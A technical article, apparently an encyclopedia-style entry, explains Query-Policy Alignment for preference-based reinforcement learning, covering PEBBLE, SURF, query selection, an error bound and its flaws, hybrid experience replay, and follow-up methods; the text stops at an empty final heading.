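# Query-Policy Alignment (QPA) in preference-based reinforcement learning

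## How an agent learns from preferences, and how PEBBLE and SURF do it

Query-Policy Alignment (QPA) is a method for training reinforcement learning agents using feedback from a person who compares short clips of the agent's behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. The five authors, based at Tsinghua University, presented an early version at an ICML workshop in 2023 and the full paper as a spotlight poster at ICLR in 2024. QPA aims to reduce wasted human effort. Earlier systems often asked people about behaviour the agent no longer showed, so their answers did little to help with what it was learning at the time.

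In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as it can over time. Somebody has to write the function that produces the reward, which is the hard part of many tasks. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), an overseer instead picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the system learns a reward function that agrees with the choices. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes a simulated two-legged walker that reached the maximum score on a standard hand-written reward by walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, the same kind of agent walked on both legs.

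### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and later systems kept the same basic loop. The version that QPA modifies runs as follows.

1. The agent acts in its environment under the current policy, and the system stores every step.
2. At intervals the system cuts segments out of the stored trajectories and pairs them. A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, 50 steps long in most of the QPA experiments. A pair of segments is a query.
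3. The overseer picks the better segment in each pair.
4. The system fits the reward model to all the answers so far. The reward model is a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number.
5. The system runs the new reward model over the stored experience and replaces the old rewards (relabelling).
6. The agent updates its policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and goes on acting.

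On Walker-walk, a simulated walking task, Hu and colleagues held a session of ten queries every 20,000 environment steps until they had 100 answers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so 100 answers would take a person less than ten minutes. At the same pace, the 10,000 answers Hu and colleagues used on Humanoid-stand, a harder task, would take eight to fourteen hours. This is why researchers are interested in feedback efficiency, the performance an agent reaches for a given number of answered queries. Sample efficiency is the performance it reaches for a given number of environment steps.

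The questions have to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the answers at the beginning, the agent later reached situations that the early clips didn't cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

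### From choices to rewards

An answer is a single choice between two segments, while the agent needs a number for every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. Write $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ for the segments and $\hat r$ for the reward model. The predicted probability that the overseer prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}$$

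where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the probability that one beats the other. Here too only the gap matters. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes nothing, so long as the two segments have the same length.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 over $\sigma^1$ and 2 over $\sigma^0$. The predicted probability that the overseer prefers $\sigma^1$ is then $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 0.73. If each segment has 50 steps, an average reward difference of 0.02 per step is enough to produce this probability.

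To fit the reward model, the system minimises the cross-entropy loss over the answered queries,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\right]$$

with $y = 1$ if the overseer chose $\sigma^1$ and $y = 0$ if the choice was $\sigma^0$. In the example the loss is about 0.31 if the overseer picks $\sigma^1$, as the model expected, and about 1.31 otherwise. Training raises the predicted rewards along the chosen segment and lowers them along the other, and the surprising answer pushes about 2.7 times as hard. Since only the sums enter the formula, one answer cannot reveal which of the 50 steps made a segment better. The reward model has to infer that from what the preferred segments have in common over many answers.

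Most experiments replace the person with a scripted overseer, a program that adds up the true reward in each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. The agent never sees the true reward, but the researchers can use it to score the result. Because an overseer that makes no mistakes is unrealistic, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote imperfect ones in *B-Pref*. One chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, another gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and others skip pairs of poor segments, call near-ties equal, or give more weight to the end of a segment. B-Pref is also a code framework with reference implementations of the main algorithms. Hu and colleagues built QPA on it, though their benchmark runs use the error-free overseer.

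### Learning from old experience

PEBBLE, SURF and QPA all train the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced. Its critic is a Q-function: a network that estimates how much reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Its actor is the policy, which training shifts towards actions with high Q-values. The critic learns from transitions, records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Leaving the entropy bonus aside, each update moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ closer to

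$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

which is the reward for this step plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$, with the next action $a'$ drawn from the current policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 in these experiments. The entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random, in proportion to a temperature $\alpha$. It makes the agent explore more widely and keeps the policy from settling too early.

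The transitions come from a replay buffer, which stores past experience. SAC is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from steps an older policy took, so one step in the environment can serve many updates. On-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) need new samples from the current policy for their updates. Haarnoja and colleagues identify this as one cause of poor sample efficiency. They say the number of samples needed grows with task difficulty, because harder tasks need both more updates and more samples per update.

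Christiano and colleagues still chose on-policy algorithms because their reward model kept changing during training, and on-policy methods handle a changing reward better. Lee, Smith and Abbeel later rebuilt the system around PPO as a baseline, called PrefPPO in B-Pref. For on-policy algorithms, the B-Pref procedure empties the buffer after every iteration, so PrefPPO draws its queries from fresh behaviour. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem they identified does not arise in on-policy methods. But these methods need far more environment steps, and QPA is an attempt to get fresh queries without the extra steps.

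### PEBBLE

Off-policy learning is harder when the reward is an estimate that keeps changing. Each stored transition carries the reward that the model predicted at the time, so once the model changes, the critic learns from a mixture of old and new predictions. PEBBLE therefore relabels the entire replay buffer after every update of the reward model. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE's components separately on Quadruped-walk, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, using 1,400 queries. Relabelling alone brought a large improvement, and unsupervised pre-training added to it.

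Pre-training deals with the first queries. An untrained agent moves at random, and an overseer can say little of use about two clips of random twitching. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps in which nobody gives feedback and the agent tries to visit as wide a range of states as possible. Formally it maximises an estimate of the entropy of the states it visits. In practice it receives the intrinsic reward

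$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among those in the replay buffer. A state far from anything the agent has seen earns more. The first queries then show varied behaviour, and the agent can also reuse the exploratory steps later, once the system has relabelled them.

With both parts, PEBBLE could match, on several locomotion tasks, the performance of SAC trained on the true reward. The researchers also used human preferences to teach a simulated one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 queries.

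### SURF

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) keeps PEBBLE as the backbone and changes how the reward model learns. The replay buffer contains a practically unlimited supply of segment pairs that nobody has judged. SURF samples these pairs uniformly at random and uses the reward model to label them, marking the segment with the higher predicted probability as preferred. It adds these pseudo-labels to the loss alongside the real answers, but only when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.999 on three of the tasks and 0.99 on the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6 between the two summed rewards, and 0.999 requires a gap of about 6.9. SURF would therefore exclude the pair in the worked example, which has a gap of 1.

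Pseudo-labels add no new information about what the overseer wants. They train the reward model on its own confident predictions about behaviour nobody has judged, which makes it more confident there. If a prediction is wrong, training reinforces the error, and the confidence threshold is the only safeguard. Park and colleagues found that SURF worked well across a range of thresholds but performed worse at 0.95, a common setting in image classification.

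SURF also uses temporal cropping to get many training examples from one real answer. It takes a pair of 60-step segments and crops both to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps. The lengths must match because the formula compares sums, but the crops may start at different points. This works because an overseer would probably give the same verdict on slightly shifted clips. On Window Open, a task in which a simulated robot arm opens a window, SURF matched SAC with the true reward after 400 queries, compared with 2,500 in the original PEBBLE experiments.

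PEBBLE and SURF were the leading methods of their kind in 2021 and 2022. They are of interest now because Hu and colleagues used them as baselines for QPA, not because they are the best systems available.

### Which pairs to show

The loop leaves open which segments the overseer should compare. Ideally the system would choose the queries whose answers improve the agent most. As Lee and colleagues explain in the PEBBLE paper, computing this would mean averaging over all the trajectories that the updated policy might produce, which is intractable. Practical schemes look instead for answers that are likely to change the reward model. Lee and colleagues define the usual ones in B-Pref:

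- Uniform selection draws pairs at random from the buffer.
- Ensemble disagreement uses several reward models with different random starting weights, three in PEBBLE and SURF, and picks the pairs on which their predicted probabilities vary most.
- Entropy-based selection uses a single predictor and picks the pairs about which it is least certain, those with a probability closest to 0.5.
- Coverage-based selection picks pairs that differ from one another. It joins the states of both segments into one long vector and chooses vectors greedily, so that no candidate lies far from a chosen one.

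Every scheme except uniform selection first draws a random batch with more pairs than it needs (ten times as many in SURF) and picks its queries from that batch. Entropy and disagreement can give opposite results. If three reward models all put the probability at 0.5, entropy is at its highest and disagreement is zero. If they put it at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, disagreement is high, and one model will be badly wrong whichever way the overseer answers. B-Pref also includes hybrids that first select uncertain pairs and then choose a varied subset of them.

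PEBBLE originally used entropy to select queries. The main B-Pref comparison and the SURF and QPA experiments all ran it with ensemble disagreement instead, so "PEBBLE" refers to that version in the comparisons with QPA. How much these methods improve on random selection varies by task.

None of these scores accounts for the agent's current behaviour, so the current policy affects the choice of queries only through the buffer that supplies the candidates. B-Pref keeps this buffer separate from the replay buffer and the store of answered queries. It contains a copy of the agent's experience without the predicted rewards. In the PEBBLE runs of Hu and colleagues, it held the latest 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or 100,000 steps in total, so a query on Walker-walk could show behaviour from up to five feedback sessions earlier.

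## Choosing queries from the agent's recent behaviour

Hu and colleagues start from reports that selecting queries by ensemble disagreement or entropy often doesn't produce better agents, despite the extra computation. They cite the PEBBLE paper and experiments on Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), where elaborate schemes did little better than drawing pairs at random. They argue that these schemes select queries to improve the reward model as a whole, while the agent mainly needs the reward model to be accurate about its current behaviour.

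### Informative queries in B-Pref

B-Pref compares the schemes directly, and its results are less discouraging. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ran each scheme ten times. Ensemble disagreement and entropy both beat uniform selection. Coverage-based selection did no better than uniform selection and was slower.

Agents trained with the uncertainty-based schemes earned higher returns, even though the scripted overseer, when allowed to call two segments equal, did so more often for the pairs these schemes picked. Lee and colleagues expect that uncertain queries still give the reward model a lot of information.

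The premise of the QPA paper therefore holds for coverage-based selection on this task but not for the scheme that PEBBLE and SURF use. However, Lee and colleagues tested only one simulated robot and gave every scheme the same buffer of past experience to choose from. Their result is evidence about how to rank stored pairs, whereas QPA changes which pairs are in the buffer.

Runs in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start had already shown that the timing of queries matters. Smaller shifts in timing seem to matter less. Lee and colleagues compared an even schedule with two others that used the same total number of queries. One doubled the size of the first session and then tapered off, and the other halved it and then grew. Neither brought a big gain in most environments. PEBBLE and SURF continue to collect answers as training goes on, but a late session can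 still include queries about early behaviour.

### Evidence that the queries are out of date

Hu and colleagues call this problem query-policy misalignment, meaning that the system selects queries about behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. They define it using the visitation distribution $d^\pi$, which describes how often the policy $\pi$ reaches each state and action. In their example, a robot is trying to pick up blocks, but the system asks the overseer whether the robot should harm people. The system chooses this question because the answer would improve the reward model most, but the answer does not teach the robot how to grasp a block.

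The first test for the problem used a simple two-dimensional navigation task. An agent starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving up to one unit along each axis per step. The true reward is the negative distance to the goal, and a perfect agent needs nine steps. The scripted overseer answers eight queries in all, one per session, and each segment is five steps long.

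Hu and colleagues trained PEBBLE on this task with uniform selection, with ensemble disagreement, and with policy-aligned query selection, which takes segments only from recent experience. The first query was random in every case. They plotted the segments in the third, fourth and fifth queries over the region the current policy was visiting. The segments from policy-aligned selection fell inside that region, while those from the other two methods typically fell outside it. The agent also learned the task considerably better with policy-aligned selection.

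Suppose the agent reliably gets to (4, 4) but is unsure how to go on. One segment continues diagonally to (9, 9), and its distances to the goal over five steps add up to about 21. Another runs sideways to (9, 4), and its distances add up to about 34. The overseer prefers the first, which is directly relevant to the agent's next decision. Comparing two wandering segments near the start would also give the reward model information, but about a stretch the agent already crosses without trouble. Hu and colleagues found that the reward learned from recent segments discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did.

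Eight answers on a flat surface are a demonstration, so Hu and colleagues also measured misalignment on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, three simulated running and walking tasks. At every feedback session they took the segments that PEBBLE had selected and calculated their log-likelihood under the current policy, which depends on the terms

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

for the states and actions in the segment. The value is high if the current policy would probably take the same actions in the same states. For a policy that draws an action from a normal distribution, an action three standard deviations from the mean scores 4.5 lower than the mean action.

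PEBBLE's segments had a low log-likelihood on all three tasks, and the log-likelihood was substantially higher with policy-aligned selection. This confirms that PEBBLE's queries showed behaviour the agent would no longer produce. The measure covers only part of the visitation distribution, because it takes the states as given. For example, an old segment may show the walker in a stumble that the agent no longer gets into. The segment still scores well if the current policy would respond to the stumble with the same movements. The mismatch could therefore be larger than the log-likelihood indicates.

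Low likelihood alone doesn't prove that a query is wasted, because an answer about old behaviour might still improve the reward model's predictions for new behaviour. The evidence that such queries slow learning comes from the learning curves of the same runs, where PEBBLE with policy-aligned selection clearly outperformed ordinary PEBBLE on all three tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that misalignment is "the key factor causing feedback inefficiency", but this experiment can't establish that because it changed two things at once. It replaced the large buffer with a small one and ensemble disagreement with random choice. The smaller buffer is the more likely source of the gain, since random choice did worse than disagreement in B-Pref.

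### The policy-aligned buffer

The purest remedy would be to run the current policy just before each session and show the overseer only the resulting trajectories. Hu and colleagues decided against it because of the extra environment steps. On Walker-walk, ten fresh trajectories per session would add 10,000 steps to every 20,000. They settle for behaviour that is nearly current and costs nothing extra:

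1. As the agent acts, the system copies its experience into a policy-aligned buffer, which holds the most recent $N$ trajectories. Each new trajectory pushes out the oldest one.
2. When a session is due, the system draws pairs of segments from this buffer at random.
3. The rest of the loop runs as in PEBBLE.

In the B-Pref code, this mostly means reducing the size of the buffer that supplies the queries from 100 trajectories to 10. Choosing queries at random also removes the need for several reward models, so QPA trains one, while PEBBLE and SURF train three. Hu and colleagues point out that training only one would matter most if the reward model were a large language model.

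QPA keeps old answers in the training set and requires only new queries to come from the agent's recent behaviour. Hu and colleagues compare this approach to model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Several model-based methods concentrate on accurate predictions around the current policy, on the grounds that the agent has little use for accuracy elsewhere. Hu and colleagues also support the approach with an error bound that depends on how accurate the reward model is on the current policy's behaviour.

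### How old the queried behaviour can be

On Walker-walk, QPA's ten trajectories cover the last 10,000 steps, and sessions come every 20,000 steps. The segments it shows therefore all come from the second half of the interval since the previous session, and are about 5,000 steps old on average. The policy also changes during those 10,000 steps, so the segments match its current behaviour closely but not exactly.

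In PEBBLE's larger buffer, a randomly drawn segment is about 50,000 steps old on average. Only one segment in ten comes from the latest ten trajectories, so the chance that both segments in a random pair do is one in a hundred. The 100 answers on this task are collected over ten sessions, or about 200,000 steps of training. For roughly the first half of that period, PEBBLE's buffer is not yet full, so it still contains everything the agent has done, including the exploratory movements from pre-training.

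The significance of using ten trajectories varies by task, because the sessions differ in frequency and size. The last column of the table gives the total number of steps in the segments an overseer sees in one session, with two 50-step segments per query.

| Task | Steps between sessions | Queries per session | Steps in QPA's buffer | Steps shown per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 20,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
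| Quadruped-walk | 30,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

On Humanoid-stand, the buffer spans two sessions, so the overseer can see the same behaviour twice. On Quadruped-walk, the segments shown in a single session contain as many steps in total as the buffer. Since the system picks segments at random, many will overlap, and the overseer will miss other parts of the buffer.

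Segments from a very small buffer tend to resemble each other, which limits how far queries can usefully be restricted to recent behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested buffers of $N$ = 5, 10 and 50 trajectories on the locomotion tasks. QPA performed well at all three sizes, and generally better at the smaller ones. On Quadruped-run, 50 trajectories brought no improvement, which they attribute to the older behaviour in the buffer. But 5 was not always much better than 10, which they explain by the similarity between segments. Comparing two similar segments yields little information and is hard for a person to do. The chance that two random segments come from the same trajectory is one in five at $N = 5$, compared with one in fifty at $N = 50$.

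This experiment doesn't isolate query selection, because QPA also draws half of the agent's training data from the policy-aligned buffer. Changing $N$ therefore affects both the queries and the training data. Hu and colleagues used $N = 10$ trajectories for all six locomotion tasks. Among the robot-arm tasks, they used 30 for Drawer-open and Door-unlock and 60 for Door-open. QPA's buffer on Door-open was more than half the size of PEBBLE's, so fresh queries contribute less to any advantage QPA has there than they do on the locomotion tasks.

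### The exploration objection

If queries cover only recent behaviour, the reward model might never learn what the overseer would like better. Suppose the walker has learned to shuffle on its knees. Its recent trajectories all show shuffling, so the overseer can only compare one shuffle with another. A few upright steps from early in training are still in the replay buffer but never appear in a query. If the overseer had seen them, the reward model might have learned to value standing up.

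Hu and colleagues reply that searching the whole buffer finds such moments only by luck, and that the answers it uses up would be more useful elsewhere. They tested this on locomotion tasks by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire replay buffer and the rest from the policy-aligned buffer. Performance was worse than with QPA, which draws all its queries from recent behaviour. On Walker-walk, 20% would be two of the ten queries in each session. This experiment is the paper's best evidence for policy-aligned selection because it changes only the source of the queries.

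The result answers the objection for these locomotion tasks, where the true reward rises gradually with things like forward speed and an upright torso, so an agent that keeps making small improvements is usually heading the right way. An environment in which the agent must first get worse to get better, or in which the reward is zero almost everywhere, would be a harder test. The replay buffer also contains only what the agent has already done, much of it under earlier and less capable policies. The result is therefore a good reason not to go back over old experience, but weaker evidence about whether to show the overseer behaviour that is new to the agent.

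Hu and colleagues also distinguish exploration through the choice of queries, which determines what the overseer sees, from exploration by the agent. SAC's entropy bonus makes the agent try varied actions, which then enter the policy-aligned buffer and can appear in queries. In their account, exploration comes from the bonus, and the queries apply the limited feedback to the behaviour that results. QPA performed worse when they removed the bonus, so it evidently depends on the agent's own exploration, but it is uncertain whether SAC's random variation is enough.

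### Widening the region around the policy

Later researchers still asked about behaviour close to the current policy, but found problems with asking only about that. Zhu et al. (2024) presented an early version of one such method at a NeurIPS workshop, in *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They combined a policy-aligned query mechanism with exploration near the policy, and found that deliberately encouraging diversity in the feedback let them get substantially more out of the same amount of it.

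The full method, Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE), followed at the main conference a year later. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the preference buffer, which stores the answered queries. A reward model trained on this buffer is reliable only on trajectories similar to those in it. The agent keeps producing unfamiliar trajectories because each policy update takes it slightly beyond what it did before.

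Suppose the walker has had feedback on short steps and now begins to lengthen its stride. The reward model has to estimate the reward for long strides. If the estimate is too high, the next update pushes the policy further in that direction. An equally large error about cartwheels would do no harm for now, since the policy is far from producing one. Zhu and colleagues agree with the QPA paper that errors close to the policy matter most, but they differ on how to prevent them. QPA uses the agent's recent trajectories as they are, and these may include too few examples of behaviour close to the policy's own.

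PPE has two parts. A proximal-policy extension sends the agent to explore rarely sampled regions near its current policy, which provides trajectories for queries about those regions. A mixture distribution query then selects a balance of trajectories that resemble those in the preference buffer and trajectories that fall outside it. The similar trajectories keep the reward model accurate where it already works, while the others extend it to behaviour the agent may soon adopt. Zhu and colleagues report that PPE made better use of both feedback and environment steps than their baselines in continuous control tasks.

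Hu and colleagues' unsuccessful 20% and 50% runs mixed in queries from anywhere in the agent's past, while PPE looks for unfamiliar behaviour around the current policy. The two results are compatible, since a wider range of queries can help if the additions are close to what the agent will do next, but the same number of additions from behaviour it has abandoned can be a waste.

### Likelihood and resets

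Like the QPA paper, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* that many selection schemes fail because their queries come from outdated experience with a low likelihood under the current policy. Their method, PoLiCER, uses that likelihood to select queries. QPA's experiments used the log-likelihood only to check queries afterwards, and limited the eligible trajectories to recent ones.

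A trajectory's age is only a proxy for how well it represents what the agent would do now. Shortly after a sudden improvement, the last ten trajectories may consist mostly of behaviour from before it, while in a long period without progress, a trajectory from 50,000 steps ago could be as representative as a recent one. A likelihood score can distinguish these cases. But if it scores only the actions, it has the same flaw as the log-likelihood test, which ignores how often the agent reaches the states.

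Heo and colleagues also identify a drawback of policy-aligned queries that the QPA paper does not discuss. Relying on them alone can make the guidance too local and lead to overestimation, as the model overfits to early feedback. Overestimation is a well-known problem for critics that learn from their own predictions. The policy moves towards the actions with the highest Q-values, including actions whose values are too high by mistake, and the critic then uses these inflated values as targets for other states.

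The training loop fits the reward model to early answers more often than to later ones. On Walker-walk, the first round of fitting uses only the first ten answers, which are then reused in all nine later rounds, while the last ten answers are used only once. With policy-aligned selection, those first answers also all concern the narrow range of behaviour of an agent that has barely begun to learn.

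PoLiCER addresses this by resetting the reward estimator and its associated Q-function so that both can relearn without the bias they acquired from the earliest feedback. It resets them selectively, using the critic's outputs to decide when. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods across locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Because PoLiCER combines a new selection rule with resets, this overall result does not isolate the gain from choosing queries by likelihood.

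## Training the agent and the reward model on recent data

Queries about recent behaviour make the reward model more accurate there, but the agent benefits only if its critic also learns from that behaviour. PEBBLE's critic trains on transitions drawn uniformly from the whole replay buffer, so most of its updates use old behaviour. QPA adds hybrid experience replay, which gives recent transitions a larger share of the critic's training. It also uses data augmentation to get more training examples for the reward model from each answer. Hu and colleagues motivate the design with a bound on the critic's error.

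### The error bound

The bound involves three Q-functions, all for the current policy $\pi$. $Q_r^\pi$ is the exact Q-function under the true reward $r$, $Q_{\hat r}^\pi$ is the exact Q-function under the learned reward $\hat r$, and $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate of $Q_{\hat r}^\pi$. Each error is an average absolute difference over the visitation distribution:

$$\lVert f \rVert_{d^\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\,|f(s,a)|\,\right]$$

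Suppose the reward error $\lVert \hat r - r \rVert_{d^\pi}$ is at most $\epsilon$ and the critic's estimation error $\lVert Q_{\hat r}^\pi - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi}$ is at most $\alpha$. Then

$$\lVert Q_r^\pi - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

To prove this, Hu and colleagues use the triangle inequality to split the total error into the gap between the two exact Q-functions and the gap between $Q_{\hat r}^\pi$ and $\hat Q$. The second gap is at most $\alpha$ by assumption. For the first, write $\Delta = Q_r^\pi - Q_{\hat r}^\pi$. Both Q-functions equal the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next, so

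$$\Delta(s,a) = r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

Averaging the absolute values gives $\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon + \gamma\lVert\Delta\rVert$. Repeatedly substituting this inequality into itself gives $\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

Policy-aligned query selection and data augmentation are meant to reduce $\epsilon$, and hybrid experience replay is meant to reduce $\alpha$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the reward error by 100, so an average error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1 in the Q-values. Both $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ are averages over the current policy's behaviour, so a mistake about something the agent never does doesn't increase either. Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuitive explanation of their method and don't claim that it is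 tight.

### Where the bound fails

The recursive step treats the average of $\Delta$ over next states as the average over current states. This is correct only if state-action pairs drawn from $d^\pi$ still follow $d^\pi$ after the agent moves one step under the policy. The agent's long-run distribution has this property, but the discounted visitation distribution common in reinforcement learning theory, which gives step $t$ a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, generally does not. Hu and colleagues do not specify which distribution they mean.

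A two-state example shows that the bound can fail with discounting. The agent starts in one state, moves to a second and stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.9, the learned reward is wrong by 1 in the second state only, and the critic is perfect, so $\alpha = 0$.

| | First state | Second state | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted weight | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Reward error | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
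| Error in Q | 9 | 10 | 9.9 |

The bound gives $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$, but the true average error is 9.9. The long-run distribution puts all the weight on the second state, so the bound and the error are both 10.

This flaw probably matters little in practice. Even with discounting, $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ still bounds the average error at the start of an episode, which is 9 in the example. The policy-aligned buffer also weights every step equally, and a walker that has learned its gait spends most of an episode repeating it, so the buffer's distribution is close to the long-run one.

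The same error occurs in a paper that Hu and colleagues cite as an inspiration for hybrid replay. In *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2020) present a theorem that one exact update multiplies the distance between any two Q-functions by at most $\gamma$ if the distance is weighted by $d^\pi$, and that no other weighting guarantees this. Their proof requires an unchanging distribution, but they define $d^\pi$ as a discounted sum. If two Q-functions differ by 1 in the second state above and agree in the first, an update still shrinks their distance, but only to 0.95 times its previous value, not 0.9.

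Another weakness is that preferences alone cannot make $\epsilon$ small. They do not fix the overall level of the rewards, so a reward model can agree with every preference and still be too high by 0.5 at each step. The bound then allows an error of 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, even though adding 0.5 to every reward does not change which actions are best in a task that never ends.

The bound also covers only how well the critic evaluates the current policy, and an accurate evaluation doesn't guarantee that the next update will improve the policy. Suppose a task has a single state, and the agent takes action A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. The true reward is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, but the reward model scores A correctly and gives B a reward of 1. Since the agent rarely takes B, $\epsilon$ is only 0.01, and the critic's error is at most 1 on a true value of about 50. But B now has a higher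 estimated value than A, so the next updates make the agent take B more often. Zhu and colleagues warn about this kind of error just outside the current policy's behaviour. In QPA, the mistake would at least show up in later queries once the agent took B more often.

Lower error in the Q-values doesn't guarantee faster improvement either. *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the agent can stop at once for 2 points or collect 1 point and continue. The best policy continues to the end, for a total of 5 points. Favouring transitions with reliable targets made the Q-values accurate sooner, but it concentrated updates on the stopping actions and needed more iterations than unweighted updates to find the best policy.

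### Hybrid experience replay

QPA's hybrid replay samples half of each training batch uniformly from the whole replay buffer and half uniformly from the policy-aligned buffer, or 512 transitions from each with a batch size of 1,024. After 200,000 steps on Walker-walk, the ten latest trajectories make up 5% of the agent's experience. Uniform replay would take about 51 transitions per batch from them, while hybrid replay takes about 538, because the half drawn from the whole buffer also includes some recent transitions. Each recent transition is then 21 times as likely to enter a batch as an older one. Once the overseer has given all the answers and the reward model is final, QPA goes back to uniform replay.

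Earlier work used simpler versions of this idea. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, found that a large replay buffer can slow learning because new experience takes longer to have an effect. If an agent replays one random transition per step from a full buffer of a million, a new transition has a 0.1% chance of being replayed within the next 1,000 steps. With a buffer of 10,000, the chance is 9.5%. Zhang and Sutton therefore put the newest transition into every batch, alongside nine random ones. With a large buffer, this helped considerably in a grid world and a lunar landing task, but not much in Pong.

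Sinha and colleagues came closer to QPA's design. They kept a "fast" buffer of 10,000 recent transitions, the same size as QPA's ten trajectories on the locomotion tasks, and a "slow" buffer of a million. The fast buffer influenced the critic only indirectly. A separate network learned to tell transitions from the two buffers apart, and those that resembled recent ones counted for more in the critic's updates. On a simulated humanoid, the correlation between the critic's estimates and values measured from actual runs rose from 0.41 to 0.74. This is more direct evidence that favouring recent data reduces $\alpha$ than anything in the QPA paper, although the humanoid task had a fixed reward.

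Liu and colleagues derived how to weight transitions to minimise regret, the return an agent loses by not following the best policy. In continuous tasks, the weight depends on the product of three factors: how much more often the transition occurs under the current policy than in the buffer, how far the updated Q-value still is from its update target, and how close it is to the optimal Q-value. Hybrid replay approximates only the first factor, so it treats a recent transition with a badly wrong Q-value like any other recent transition.

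#### When recency helps

Newer work suggests that recency alone may not explain much of QPA's gain. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) varied the replay volume, the number of transitions an agent trains on per environment step. On 13 simulated humanoid tasks, favouring recent transitions helped substantially at low replay volumes but made little difference at high ones, because uniform replay already sampled recent transitions many times.

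The largest batch in that comparison was 256, a quarter of QPA's batch size. If QPA makes one update per environment step, as is usual for SAC, it falls at the high-volume end, where favoring recent data helped little. But Korniak and colleagues' agents learned from fixed rewards. In QPA, the overseer's latest answers have also just corrected the rewards of recent transitions, which is another reason to concentrate the critic's training on them.

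Korniak and colleagues also compared three samplers whose samples were equally recent on average. The sampler that focused most on the latest experience did worse than uniform replay, and the one that favoured recent transitions gradually, while still drawing on the whole buffer, did best. This supports QPA's decision to sample half of each batch from the whole buffer. It also suggests that a gradual decline might work better than QPA's sudden drop, which makes a transition 21 times less likely to enter a batch as soon as it leaves the policy-aligned buffer.

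Hu and colleagues tested values of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 for $\omega$, the share of each batch that comes from the policy-aligned buffer. Performance on the locomotion tasks was about the same at 0.5 and 0.8 but fell at 0, which is ordinary uniform replay. After 200,000 steps on Walker-walk, recent transitions would make up 5% of a batch at $\omega = 0$, 52% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.8. The exact share of recent data therefore seems to matter little once it is large. They did not test $\omega = 1$, which would remove older experience altogether. Zhang and Sutton's results suggest that this could be risky. In their grid world, a neural network that learned only from the latest 100 transitions learned nothing, probably because it overfitted to them.

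### Twenty snippets from each query

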